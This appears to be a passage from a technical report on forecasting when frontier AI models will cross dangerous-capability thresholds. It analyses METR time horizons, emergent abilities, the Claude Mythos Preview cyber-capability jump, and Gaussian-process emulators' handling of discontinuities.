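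The estimated f is close to a straight line, except that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task in the suite is therefore not much harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes took much less improvement in the models than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves on families of tasks left out of the fit, and both versions scored better than a shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. The advantage came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For several of these, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% intervals. This is direct evidence against the fifth premise, because a bootstrap that always fits the same curve cannot show that the curve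 has the wrong shape. For the strongest models, all the curves nearly coincide.

When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the estimated abilities to match METR's chart, the two series were almost identical. METR's trend may therefore track ability well even where its conversion into human time is wrong.

A forecaster has to know how f behaves beyond the longest tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could become flat or steep there. Suppose ability keeps improving at the rate that now doubles horizons every 3.6 months. If difficulty rises half as fast with task length between a week and a month as it did for shorter tasks, models go from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon in under four months instead of seven. If it rises twice as fast, they take about 15 months.

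### Four shapes of progress

METR relates horizons to dates by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which assumes that horizons grow exponentially. In February 2026, an outside analyst published a Bayesian reanalysis that tested other growth curves. It combined METR's two steps into one model, in which each AI model has an ability, each task has a difficulty that depends partly on its length, and average ability follows a curve over time.

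The analyst tried four curves for ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The straight line corresponds to METR's exponential trend, while the quadratic and the fitted power law make horizons grow faster than exponentially. All four fit Time Horizon 1.1 about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, which is small for a score summed over the whole data set, and their average squared errors were nearly identical.

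The four curves gave very different forecasts. The one that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the other three eventually reach any horizon. The analyst also forecast when models would reach a horizon of 125 years at 80% success, a possible marker of fully automated coding. Giving the quadratic and the power law equal weight led to an average date of about April 2031, and the straight line put it roughly 1.7 years later. The levelling-off curve almost never reached that horizon. The data hardly favoured any of the curves, so the analyst relied on prior beliefs to choose between them.

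METR staff replied that the public data went back to 2019 and that some of the curves looked unlikely to fit the earlier models. They guessed that the best fit over the whole period would be a straight line or a power law slightly faster than exponential. When the analyst refitted all four curves to the longer series, the gap between their scores shrank to about three points. But the older models added a visible bend that no single smooth curve fitted well. The analyst considered a line with a breakpoint but didn't try one.

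METR's methods page gives a different argument against a levelling-off curve: growth in horizons has shown no sign of slowing. It also explains that the data cannot settle the matter because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. METR also has the opposite worry, that growth could accelerate. In the AI Futures Project's timelines model, the date of automated coding moves between 2028 and 2050 depending on a single constant that sets how quickly horizon growth accelerates, and there is little data to estimate it.

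The reanalysis also disputed METR's 80% horizons. Tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty for AI that one standard deviation of difficulty is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times longer. An 80% horizon can therefore mean either the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of all tasks of that length. Suppose a model has a 95% chance on half of the one-hour tasks and a 35% chance on the other half. It would have a 76% chance on a task midway between them in log-odds, but would succeed on only 65% of all the one-hour tasks. At 50%, the two definitions agree, because the hard and easy tasks balance.

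For Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The analyst originally wrote that METR's figure roughly followed the first definition. METR staff replied that it was closer to the second, since METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, easy or hard, and the analyst accepted the correction.

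The large difference between 5 and 42 minutes was still unexplained. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, also by the second definition. The likely reason for the difference is that the outside analyst treated measured and estimated human times alike. Errors in the estimates then looked like real differences in difficulty, which exaggerated the spread and shortened the 80% horizon. The analyst agreed that this would explain the gap and said that allowing for errors in the human times would widen all the intervals. Two careful Bayesian analyses of nearly the same data produced 80% horizons that differed by more than a factor of ten.

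### What a Gaussian process would add

A Gaussian process could replace the four curves with a continuous range of shapes:

average ability at time t = a + bt + δ(t)

Here a + bt is a straight line and δ is a Gaussian process with mean zero. Curves drawn from this model include steady growth, growth that speeds up for a year and then returns to the trend, and a bend like the one in the older data. The analyst would no longer have to pick a few formulas in advance, and the uncertainty about the past trend would include the shapes between them.

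It would give no information about which shape continues. Suppose δ has a length-scale of one year and a standard deviation of one doubling. Two years after the last result, the forecast has almost returned to the straight line, which at the current rate is about 6.7 doublings above today's horizon. If progress stopped today, the true value would be 6.7 standard deviations below the forecast. The emulator would give a plateau almost no probability, even though the levelling-off curve fitted the existing data about as well as the others.

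The analyst could choose a larger standard deviation, but it would have to be about 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten, to put a complete halt in horizon growth at the edge of the 95% interval. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, the interval after two years would then run from one working week to about 200 working years. An interval that wide might reflect the real uncertainty, but a developer could not plan much around it.

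An analyst could also use each of the four curves as a mean function and weight them by how well they predict the data. Because their scores are so close, the weights would depend mostly on the analyst's prior.

A Gaussian process would be more useful for f, the relationship between human time and difficulty. More than 200 tasks cover human times from a second to 30 hours, so the process would interpolate within that range and show where the tasks leave the curve uncertain. Beyond the longest task, it would return to its mean function, and the analyst would again have to assume how difficulty rises with human time.

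### Which errors more data would shrink

The table shows how much each main error shifts the crossing date, assuming a doubling time of 3.6 months. The first four rows use figures from analyses of the older suite.

| Source of error | Effect on a recent 50% horizon | Shift in crossing date | Would more data shrink it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Factor of about 2 either way | 3.6 months either way | Yes, with more long tasks |
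| Random errors in human times | 0–60% lower, perhaps 30% | 0–5 months later | Yes, with more timed attempts |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2 months later | Partly |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1–2 months earlier | Only with records of why people failed |
| Error shared by all human times | Factor of 2.3 either way, if as large as the spread between people | 4 months either way | No |
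| Shape of future growth | None | Years, or no crossing | No, until later models arrive |

METR's published intervals include the error in the first row and mostly leave out the rest. This is tolerable for forecasts of the next few months, because the other errors are about as large as the one METR reports or smaller. For a threshold several years away, the error in the last row matters more than all the others together, and no number of extra tests on today's models would reduce it much.

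Combining the first and fifth rows gives a rough idea of how much wider an interval might need to be. If the factor of two is a 95% interval and the factor of 2.3 is one standard deviation, the combined 95% interval extends by a factor of about six each way, which moves the date by about nine months in either direction instead of 3.6. This interval may be too wide, since METR's professionals are unlikely to all be faster or slower than intended by as much as individuals differ from one another.

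Whether the shared error matters depends on how a developer defines the threshold. If the developer sets it at eight hours on METR's tasks, using METR's human times, the same error affects both the model's horizon and the threshold and largely cancels out. If the developer means eight hours of work by a real attacker, the error doesn't cancel, and the choice of tasks may matter even more. METR found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons of about 9 and 16 minutes on the companies' real work. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. A gap that large equals about a year and a half of progress at the current rate.

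## Whether dangerous capabilities appear suddenly

The second premise is that capability changes smoothly, both between the points tested and beyond them. The best-known challenge to it is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On a typical chart, scores stay near chance until training compute reaches some level, then rise well above chance.

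Four different things can produce such a chart:

- **A true discontinuity.** Models have either almost none of the ability or a lot of it, however closely spaced they are in compute.
- **A steep but continuous rise.** Models of intermediate size would have intermediate ability, but nobody has trained or tested them.
- **A scoring artefact.** The underlying ability improves steadily, but the test gives no credit until a model gets everything right.
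- **An unrecorded input.** The developer changed something that the forecaster's table leaves out, such as the training data.

Only a true discontinuity contradicts the second premise outright. Testing more models would reveal a steep rise, and a finer score would reveal a scoring artefact. An unrecorded input violates the first premise, that capability depends on a few measurable inputs. All four cases are equally bad for a developer whose safeguards are not ready.

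Many published jumps in capability could be either discontinuities or steep rises, because the models tested were too far apart in scale to tell. On the knowledge test MMLU, for example, DeepMind's Gopher model with 7 billion parameters scored at about chance, and the one with 280 billion scored much higher. Wei and colleagues list no Gopher model between these two, and their figures show that the larger one used 43 times as much compute. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the gap in compute was 66-fold.

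### A task with 20 steps

Suppose a cyberattack needs 20 steps and a single failure ends it. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Whole attack succeeds | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 1% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 7.9 | 12% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 12.2 | 36% | 99% |
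| 0.99 | 18.0 | 82% | over 99.9% |

From the weakest model to the strongest, the success rate per step rises by less than a quarter, while the success rate for the whole attack rises about 70-fold. An evaluator who gives each model ten attempts and records only completed attacks has an 89% chance of seeing none from the weakest model. The second-weakest model, which succeeds 12% of the time, has a 27% chance of failing all ten attempts.

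Counting completed steps removes the surprise, since the average climbs fairly evenly from 4 to 18. Using a logarithmic scale also removes it, since the negative logarithm of the attack's success rate is always 20 times that of the step's success rate. A forecaster who can predict one rate can therefore predict the other.

This works only if evaluators know the steps and can score each one, and if the steps are about equally hard. If a model always completes 19 of an attack's 20 steps but never the remaining one, it may get nearly full marks for partial progress and still never complete the attack.

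Danger usually depends on the all-or-nothing result, since a thief who gets past 12 of 20 security measures has stolen nothing. A developer should therefore define the threshold by completed attacks but forecast it from the finer score. However, converting that score into a rate of completed attacks magnifies errors. If the forecast success rate per step is 95%, give or take 2 percentage points, the forecast for a whole 20-step attack runs from 23% to 54%. Attackers who can try again also reach a worrying success rate much sooner, as the last column shows.

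### How much of emergence is scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, applied this kind of arithmetic to published reports of sudden jumps in ability. GPT-3 models seemed to learn to add four-digit numbers suddenly when only a fully correct answer earned credit. When the researchers counted wrong characters instead, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

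Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under one of two scores, exact match with the correct answer or a right-or-wrong mark on multiple-choice questions. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two scores. In a more direct test, they rescored Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice questions using the probabilities the models gave to each answer, and the jumps in performance disappeared.

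The choice of score does not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that three BIG-Bench tasks with written answers still showed a jump under scores that give partial credit. On six tasks, they also found that models' loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy was still near chance. This is evidence of hidden progress, but they could not use it to predict when accuracy would jump. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) scored MMLU and a common-sense test by the probability of the correct answer and still found jumps on both.

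### Measuring success rates near zero

Another way to remove the surprise is to keep the all-or-nothing score and make many more attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let a model try each question until it had succeeded once or twice, up to 100,000 attempts. This can detect success rates of about 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

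They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used all but the largest to predict the largest one's scores. Their formula was

success rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. On a coding test, they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. Emoji Movie, in which a model guesses a film from emojis, is a standard example of emergence. There they predicted 0.31%, and the result was 0.26%. The forecasts did not reach far, however. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one, which implies about 2.6 times the compute.

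Less reassuringly, the method also showed that success rates accelerated faster than the formula allows on five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual rule from examples. The other three tasks had too few non-zero results to judge. Wei and colleagues had classed this group of tasks as improving smoothly, so performance that appears to improve smoothly can still rise faster than its early trend suggests.

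A chain of steps cannot explain the acceleration. Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly than the formula predicts as models grow, because the hardest step increasingly limits the result. They suggest that a model may have several internal mechanisms for solving a task, and that one that improves quickly with size eventually overtakes the others. A formula with two mechanisms fits better, but it also has more constants, and they call their test of the idea superficial. If they are right, results from small models may contain almost no information about the mechanism that will matter in larger ones.

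Cost is the main obstacle to using this method for dangerous capabilities. AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each, so 100,000 attempts at one task would cost $1 million. Measuring a success rate of about 1% is much more practical, because each success would cost roughly $1,000. The method also needs tasks that a model cannot pass by guessing, which rules out multiple-choice virology tests.

### Fine-tuning as an early signal

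Snell and colleagues tried to predict a jump in scores using only models that had not yet shown one. They fine-tuned weak models on a task and found that scores began to rise sharply at an earlier stage of pre-training than they did with ordinary prompting. The more examples they used, the earlier the rise began. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

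Their data came from partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an open-weight model family. They fitted the curve to the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The table shows how much more compute went into the first model to make the jump than into the strongest model used in a successful prediction.

| Test | Compute ratio |
|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 |
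| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1.9 |

If compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, as in the earlier examples, these ratios give about six months to a year of warning, which is long enough to install some safeguards.

However, the definition of a successful prediction was fairly generous, allowing an error of 0.1 nats, the unit of pre-training loss. In a separate forecast for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, 0.15 nats was the difference between 70 billion and about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats would mean misjudging the necessary size by a factor of nearly three. Many of the actual errors were well below 0.1 nats.

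The LLaMA 2 forecast is the closest of these experiments to a real warning. All three models solved less than 0.2% of problems on APPS, a difficult coding test, and Snell and colleagues predicted a jump at 250 to 500 billion parameters. Nobody can check this without a larger model trained on the same data. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Carrying out a cyberattack requires combining skills in this way.

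A developer could still use the approach, because fine-tuning is already part of elicitation. Varying the number of training examples gives the developer an early signal from models it has to test anyway.

### Tasks that leave the trend

Scores can depart from a simple trend in several ways besides sudden jumps. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). Scores on the other 28 got worse with scale, rose and fell, followed no clear trend, were too noisy to judge, or jumped suddenly. The data came from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), which had found that the average error over many tasks was predictable. Both findings can be true, because irregularities in single tasks partly cancel out in an average.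 A forecaster should therefore trust a trend in a broad cyber index more than a trend in one cyber test.

Small changes in the experiment can also change the shape of the curve. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, although both used some of the same training data. The studies differed in model design and the number of answer choices, among other things. On another test, scores seemed to show no trend because the models compared were too similar.

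Hu, Pan and colleagues showed with NeuNeu that an irregular curve can be predictable, but their network forecasts only the rest of a training run already under way.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) similarly concludes that careful scoring reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. It also cites evidence that pre-training loss tracks ability across changes in model size, architecture and other settings, as long as the pre-training data stays the same. Developers rarely keep the data fixed from one generation to the next, so this regularity is most useful within a single training recipe.

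### When chance decides

Most scaling charts show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked how much the chart would change if developers retrained the same model from another seed, the number that sets its random starting point. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

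At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that could handle the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao, Qin and colleagues scored the models by loss instead of exact answers, so the split is not a scoring artefact. When they varied the number of layers, they also found something close to a true discontinuity, with highly successful models appearing abruptly at three layers. Most seeds succeeded only with considerably more layers, so an ordinary chart would have shown the jump later.

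Training a large model from scratch hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so for a more realistic test they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight language model, reset its final layers to random values and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the 80 models scored near zero. With 10%, the models split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached that level with only 10%. This is weaker evidence about frontier models, because the groups differed mostly in whether a model had relearned how to answer in multiple-choice format.

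If dangerous capabilities behave this way, some uncertainty about the crossing date will remain however well a forecaster knows the curve. Suppose a developer's next three models have a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of acquiring an ability, independently of one another. The ability then has a 10% chance of first appearing in the first model, 27% in the second and 38% in the third, and a 25% chance of appearing in none of them. An early crossing is also more likely when several developers train similar models. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds.

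### Claude Mythos Preview

The closest thing to a real jump in a dangerous capability came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said the model was a leap in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and limited access to selected organisations so they could secure their software first.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. The released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

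The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is harder to interpret. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. This part of the apparent jump may largely be due to elicitation effort, an unrecorded input.

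A true discontinuity in exploitation looks unlikely because there were results in between. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview performed similarly to GPT-5.5. On CyScenarioBench, which counts only complete attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 16.6% of the time and Mythos Preview 29.2%.

Several older benchmarks were nearly saturated, so they hid much of the model's lead over GPT-5.5 until harder ones came out. The all-or-nothing result on AISI's Cooling Tower, however, may exaggerate the lead. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model succeeded at all. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had three successes between them, all three would belong to one particular model about 11% of the time. A small improvement can also have a large effect on such a result. In the 20-step example, increasing the success rate per step from 90% to 94% raises the expected number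 of successes in ten attempts from 1.2 to 2.9.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* fits this explanation. It reports continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks, as we would expect when each step gets somewhat more reliable.

An unrecorded input, model size, probably also contributed to the rise itself. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model was roughly on trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, and that the real break was developers' renewed ability to make models bigger. Costa found that closed models released in 2026 had no public compute estimates, so Anthropic could have included size in an emulator but outsiders could not. The rise was therefore most likely steep but continuous, driven partly by the increase in size.

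Earlier results gave some warning. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that models already had sophisticated cyber abilities throughout 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. Anyone following the index would have expected an ability like Mythos Preview's around November 2026, but it was announced in April. A developer who relied on that trend and needed six months to prepare safeguards would have started in May, a month after the announcement.

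*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) raises this difficulty about warning signs in general. Developers plan to stop or add safeguards when a model shows a precursor ability, which assumes a large enough gap in compute between the precursor and the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption, because no method predicts the size of the gap. In the Mythos case, about two months passed between the notable jump and the announcement.

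### How often to expect a jump

The nearest thing to a base rate comes from Wei and colleagues, who sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Scores rose smoothly on 58 tasks and suddenly on 67. They stayed at chance on 45, and the other 40 tasks fitted none of these groups.

Forecasters of dangerous capabilities often start with a test that every existing model fails. The lists contain 87 tasks on which no model before Google's PaLM had beaten chance. At least one PaLM model did on 42 of them (48%). The largest PaLM model used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, but on 14 of the 42 tasks, a smaller PaLM model beat chance with slightly less compute than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design changes may explain this, so an unrecorded input probably contributed to at least a third of these jumps.

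These frequencies are old, and they probably overstate the rate for a careful developer today, because many of the tasks had all-or-nothing scores and the models were far apart in compute. They are still a reasonable starting point for a single pass-or-fail test. When every model so far scores near zero, the chance that the next generation scores clearly above zero is perhaps one in two. The forecaster can lower that figure if partial scores are also flat, fine-tuning doesn't help, and the developer keeps the same recipe. The score after a jump may be substantial. Gopher's largest model went from chance to more than 20 points above it on a test of truthfulness, and Mythos Preview's 30% on Cooling Tower is a jump of similar size.

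Jumps should be rarer and smaller on an index that averages many tests, and measuring them in months is more useful. Mythos Preview's seven-month lead is a single case that attracted attention because it was unusual, so most new models will be closer to the trend. A developer forecasting from such an index could expect occasional crossings half a year ahead of the trend, and treat a crossing a year ahead as a bad but plausible case.

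## What an emulator does at a jump

If an emulator has results from both sides of a jump, it smooths the jump into a gradual change and gives misleading error bars around it. If it has results from only one side, as in a forecast of a first crossing, its predictions give no sign that a jump is possible.

### Ten runs on a step

Montagna and Tokdar (2013), in *Computer Emulation with Non-Stationary Gaussian Processes*, tested several emulators on a function that jumps from 0 when x ≤ 0 to 1 when x > 0. They ran the function at ten equally spaced points from −1 to 1, 0.22 apart, so five runs returned 0 and five returned 1.

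The problem shows up in a slightly simpler emulator than theirs, with a squared-exponential kernel, a constant mean and no noise. The best constant is 0.5, by symmetry. The likelihood is highest at a length-scale of about 0.2 and a signal standard deviation of 0.45. A length-scale of 0.33 makes the ten results about 77,000 times less likely, because a smoother curve would hardly ever stay flat, rise by 1 within 0.22 and go flat again. The kernel has only one length-scale, so a single jump shortens it everywhere, including the flat stretches where a long one would be right.

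| x | True value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.22 | 1 | 1.13 |
| 0.44 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 1.02 |
| 1.40 | 1 | 0.57 |

The predicted curve climbs steadily through the step, overshoots by 13% of the step's height, and then ripples. The left side mirrors this, with a dip to −0.13.

The emulator's stated standard deviation is only 0.05 to 0.06 at the first four inputs in the table, so its prediction just to either side of the step is wrong by about nine standard deviations. The variance formula doesn't contain the results, so the standard deviation is no larger in the gap with the jump than in gaps without one. Montagna and Tokdar found error bars that were too narrow in a related test, on a smooth curve with a tall, thin peak. On the step, they found that the ordinary emulator's standard deviation disagreed with the uncertainty implied by its errors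 when they left out one run at a time.

The last row of the table matters most to a forecaster. Five runs in a row returned 1, but at 1.4 the emulator predicts 0.57, because the shortened length-scale returns its prediction to the mean almost immediately. One jump in a developer's records could spoil later forecasts in the same way.

### The same step from one side

Now suppose the analyst has only the five runs to the left of the step, which all returned 0. These results match the constant mean exactly, so the likelihood keeps rising as the signal standard deviation shrinks to zero. Maximum likelihood then fails, producing an emulator that predicts 0 for every input with no uncertainty.

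A prior on the settings prevents this, but the emulator is still overconfident. With the prior that Montagna and Tokdar used in their peak example, n results of 0 give an estimated signal variance of 2/(n + 2), so the signal standard deviation after five runs is 0.53. If the length-scale is 0.55, the centre of their prior, the emulator predicts 0 for the next run, at x = 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.035. The actual value is 1, more than 28 standard deviations from the prediction.

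A Gaussian process's standard deviation grows with distance from the data, but only up to the signal standard deviation, which the flat results help to set. The documentation for *gpss*, a software package for social scientists, gives the usual defence of Gaussian processes, which is that their uncertainty grows at and beyond the edge of the data, where other methods depend heavily on the chosen model. But more flat runs below a jump lower the limit on that uncertainty, so the emulator gives the jump a lower probability. After five flat runs the limit is 0.53, and a jump of 1 far from the data would be unsurprising. After 50 flat runs the limit is 0.20, and the same jump would be five standard deviations out.

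A developer whose models have all scored close to zero on a cyber test is in this position.

### Repairs for data on both sides

Most methods for handling a jump are one of two types described in *Gaussian process modeling of heterogeneity and discontinuities using Voronoi tessellations* (2018). An analyst can change the kernel so that correlation varies across the input space, or divide the space into regions and fit a separate Gaussian process in each. Both are meant to stop results on one side of the jump from influencing predictions on the other.

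Mohammadi, Challenor and colleagues (2019), in *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes*, took the first route. One of their methods, warping, passes the input through an S-shaped function before applying an ordinary kernel. If that function is arctan(50x), the distance between the two runs on either side of the step grows from 0.22 to 2.79, while the distance between the first and last runs to the right of the step shrinks from 0.89 to 0.16. With a length-scale of 1, the correlation is then 0.02 across the step and 0.99 along the flat part, so the emulator can jump without becoming wiggly elsewhere.

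Mohammadi and colleagues' other two methods use special kernels. The Gibbs kernel has a length-scale that changes with the input, and the neural network kernel is derived from an infinitely wide neural network. They tested all three methods on a step function with two inputs and with five, using ten runs per input and 20 sets of runs. The ordinary kernels had the largest errors in both cases, and the neural network kernel was among the best.

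These methods require the analyst to specify roughly what kind of jump to expect. The Gibbs and warping versions assume that the analyst knows which input causes the jump. The neural network kernel did well on a step at 0 but badly on one at 0.5 until Mohammadi and colleagues added a setting for the location. They estimated the location as 0.457, which is close, but they had runs on both sides of the step.

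Montagna and Tokdar's own repair doesn't need the location in advance. It adds a hidden input Z, which is itself a smooth function of x that the emulator learns:

k = σ² exp(−φ(x − x′)² − φ_z(Z − Z′)²)

Here φ and φ_z control how quickly correlation falls with distance in x and in Z. If Z changes sharply at the jump, runs on opposite sides become almost uncorrelated even when they are close in x. On the ten-point step, the emulator's uncertainty was highest at the jump and fell quickly away from it, so the next run would go near the jump, where it was most useful. In a simulation of a NASA rocket booster, whose lift changes abruptly near the speed of sound, this emulator was 35% more accurate than an ordinary one after 100 runs.

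Treed Gaussian processes belong to the second family. They split the range of one input at a time, as a decision tree does, and fit an independent process in each part. A treed process did as well as the hidden-input method on the booster, but its error bars were wide everywhere on the ten-point step. Splitting leaves fewer runs for each process, and Mohammadi and colleagues consider treed processes too demanding for simulators that take a lot of computation to run. Adjetey and She (2025), in *Mind the Jumps*, find them suitable for up to about five inputs, after which the number of possible splits becomes a problem.

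Ghosh, Gavaghan and Mirams (2018), in *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces*, find the boundaries between different kinds of output before fitting an emulator. Their simulator calculates how long an electrical pulse lasts in a heart cell when a drug blocks some of its channels. For some combinations of blocked channels the pulse never starts, and for others it never ends. They trained a classifier to separate these two failures from normal pulses, then fitted an emulator to the normal pulses alone. The table compares their method with interpolation from a look-up table. Each method used 5,000 simulator runs and was tested on 100,000 combinations of four inputs.

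| Method | Wrong type of behaviour | Average error in duration |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, then emulator | 1.58% | 2.87 ms |
| Interpolation | 13.97% | 17.95 ms |

The classifier was least reliable near the boundary. At a high dose of the drug quinidine, which put most of the samples near the boundary, it misclassified 3.55% of the samples. Ghosh and colleagues suggest running the full simulator wherever the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

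Park (2022) introduced the jump Gaussian process in *Jump Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*. For each prediction, the method collects the runs nearest the new input, draws a line or curve between those that seem to belong to different regions, and uses only the runs on the same side as that input. Adjetey and She report that predictions are still difficult close to a boundary.

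Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes*, break the method into simpler steps. They sort the outputs into a high and a low group, train a classifier to predict the group from the inputs, and give the predicted probability to the emulator as an extra input. On an artificial surface with outputs scaled from 0 to 1, this reduced the typical error from 0.154 to 0.121, and their version was the best of five methods in 96 of 100 random splits of the data. On 9,503 simulations of factory transport vehicles, it was best in 95 of 100 splits, but only slightly better than an ordinary Gaussian process.

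All these tests give the emulator easier conditions than AI evaluations usually do. The artificial surface had more than 9,000 training runs and no noise, and Flowers and colleagues leave noisy functions to future work. A benchmark in *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) includes noise, but its jump is 6.5 times the standard deviation of that noise. With the noise of 0.3 in log-odds from the earlier examples, a jump that large relative to the noise would raise a model's success rate from 12% to 50%.

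### Why none of them forecasts the first jump

All of these repairs need runs on both sides of a jump to estimate it, but a forecast of a first crossing has runs on only one side. If a treed emulator places its split beyond the last result, all the data lie in one region, and their likelihood is the same however far away the split is and however large the jump is. The data rule out jumps in the range already tested, but the forecast of any jump beyond that range depends on the prior.

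After a jump, a developer could still use one of the repairs to keep that jump from distorting the forecast of the next threshold, if there are enough results at the new level.

### Putting the jump in the prior

One way to include possible jumps is to add them to a smooth forecast:

f(t) = m(t) + δ(t) + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N(t)

As before, m is the trend and δ is a Gaussian process. N(t) is the number of jumps up to time t, and each J is the size of one jump. The simplest assumption is that jumps arrive independently at a constant rate λ, so the chance of none in t years is exp(−λt). The analyst also needs a distribution for jump sizes. To forecast the crossing date, the analyst simulates smooth curves as before, then draws the dates and sizes of jumps for each curve and raises the curve by each jump's size from its date onwards.

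Adding variance to an ordinary Gaussian process isn't an adequate substitute for modeling jumps, because it turns a rare large change into frequent small ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a jump of 3 in log-odds. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives only a 0.3% chance of a rise that large by the end of the first year.

Suppose a model is now 3 log-odds below the threshold and is expected to gain 1.5 a year. The smooth forecast is a straight line whose height has a standard deviation of 0.75, so the crossing date has a median of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6 months. The analyst then adds a 10% yearly chance of a jump. The table gives the crossing date in months, first for jumps that are always large enough to cross the threshold, then for jumps whose sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.

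| Percentile of crossing date | No jumps | Jumps always cross | Jumps of varying size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 14.1 | 5.7 | 10.2 |
| 10th | 16.3 | 10.6 | 13.5 |
| 50th | 24.0 | 22.3 | 22.8 |
| 90th | 31.7 | 30.7 | 30.9 |

If a jump always crosses the threshold, including jumps in the forecast moves the median crossing date earlier by less than two months but the 5th percentile by more than eight. The smooth forecast reaches its median after two years, when the chance that a jump has occurred is still only 19%. In the first year, the smooth forecast gives almost no chance of a crossing, so nearly all the early risk comes from jumps. Leaving jumps out would make little difference to a developer who reports only the median, but a developer who plans safeguards around the 10th percentile would have to be ready almost six months sooner with jumps included.

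When jump sizes vary, the effect at the 10th percentile is about half as large. The model is now 3 below the threshold, and only 22% of jumps would be big enough to cross it, compared with 47% after a year of expected progress. Jumps are therefore most dangerous when a model is already fairly close to the threshold.

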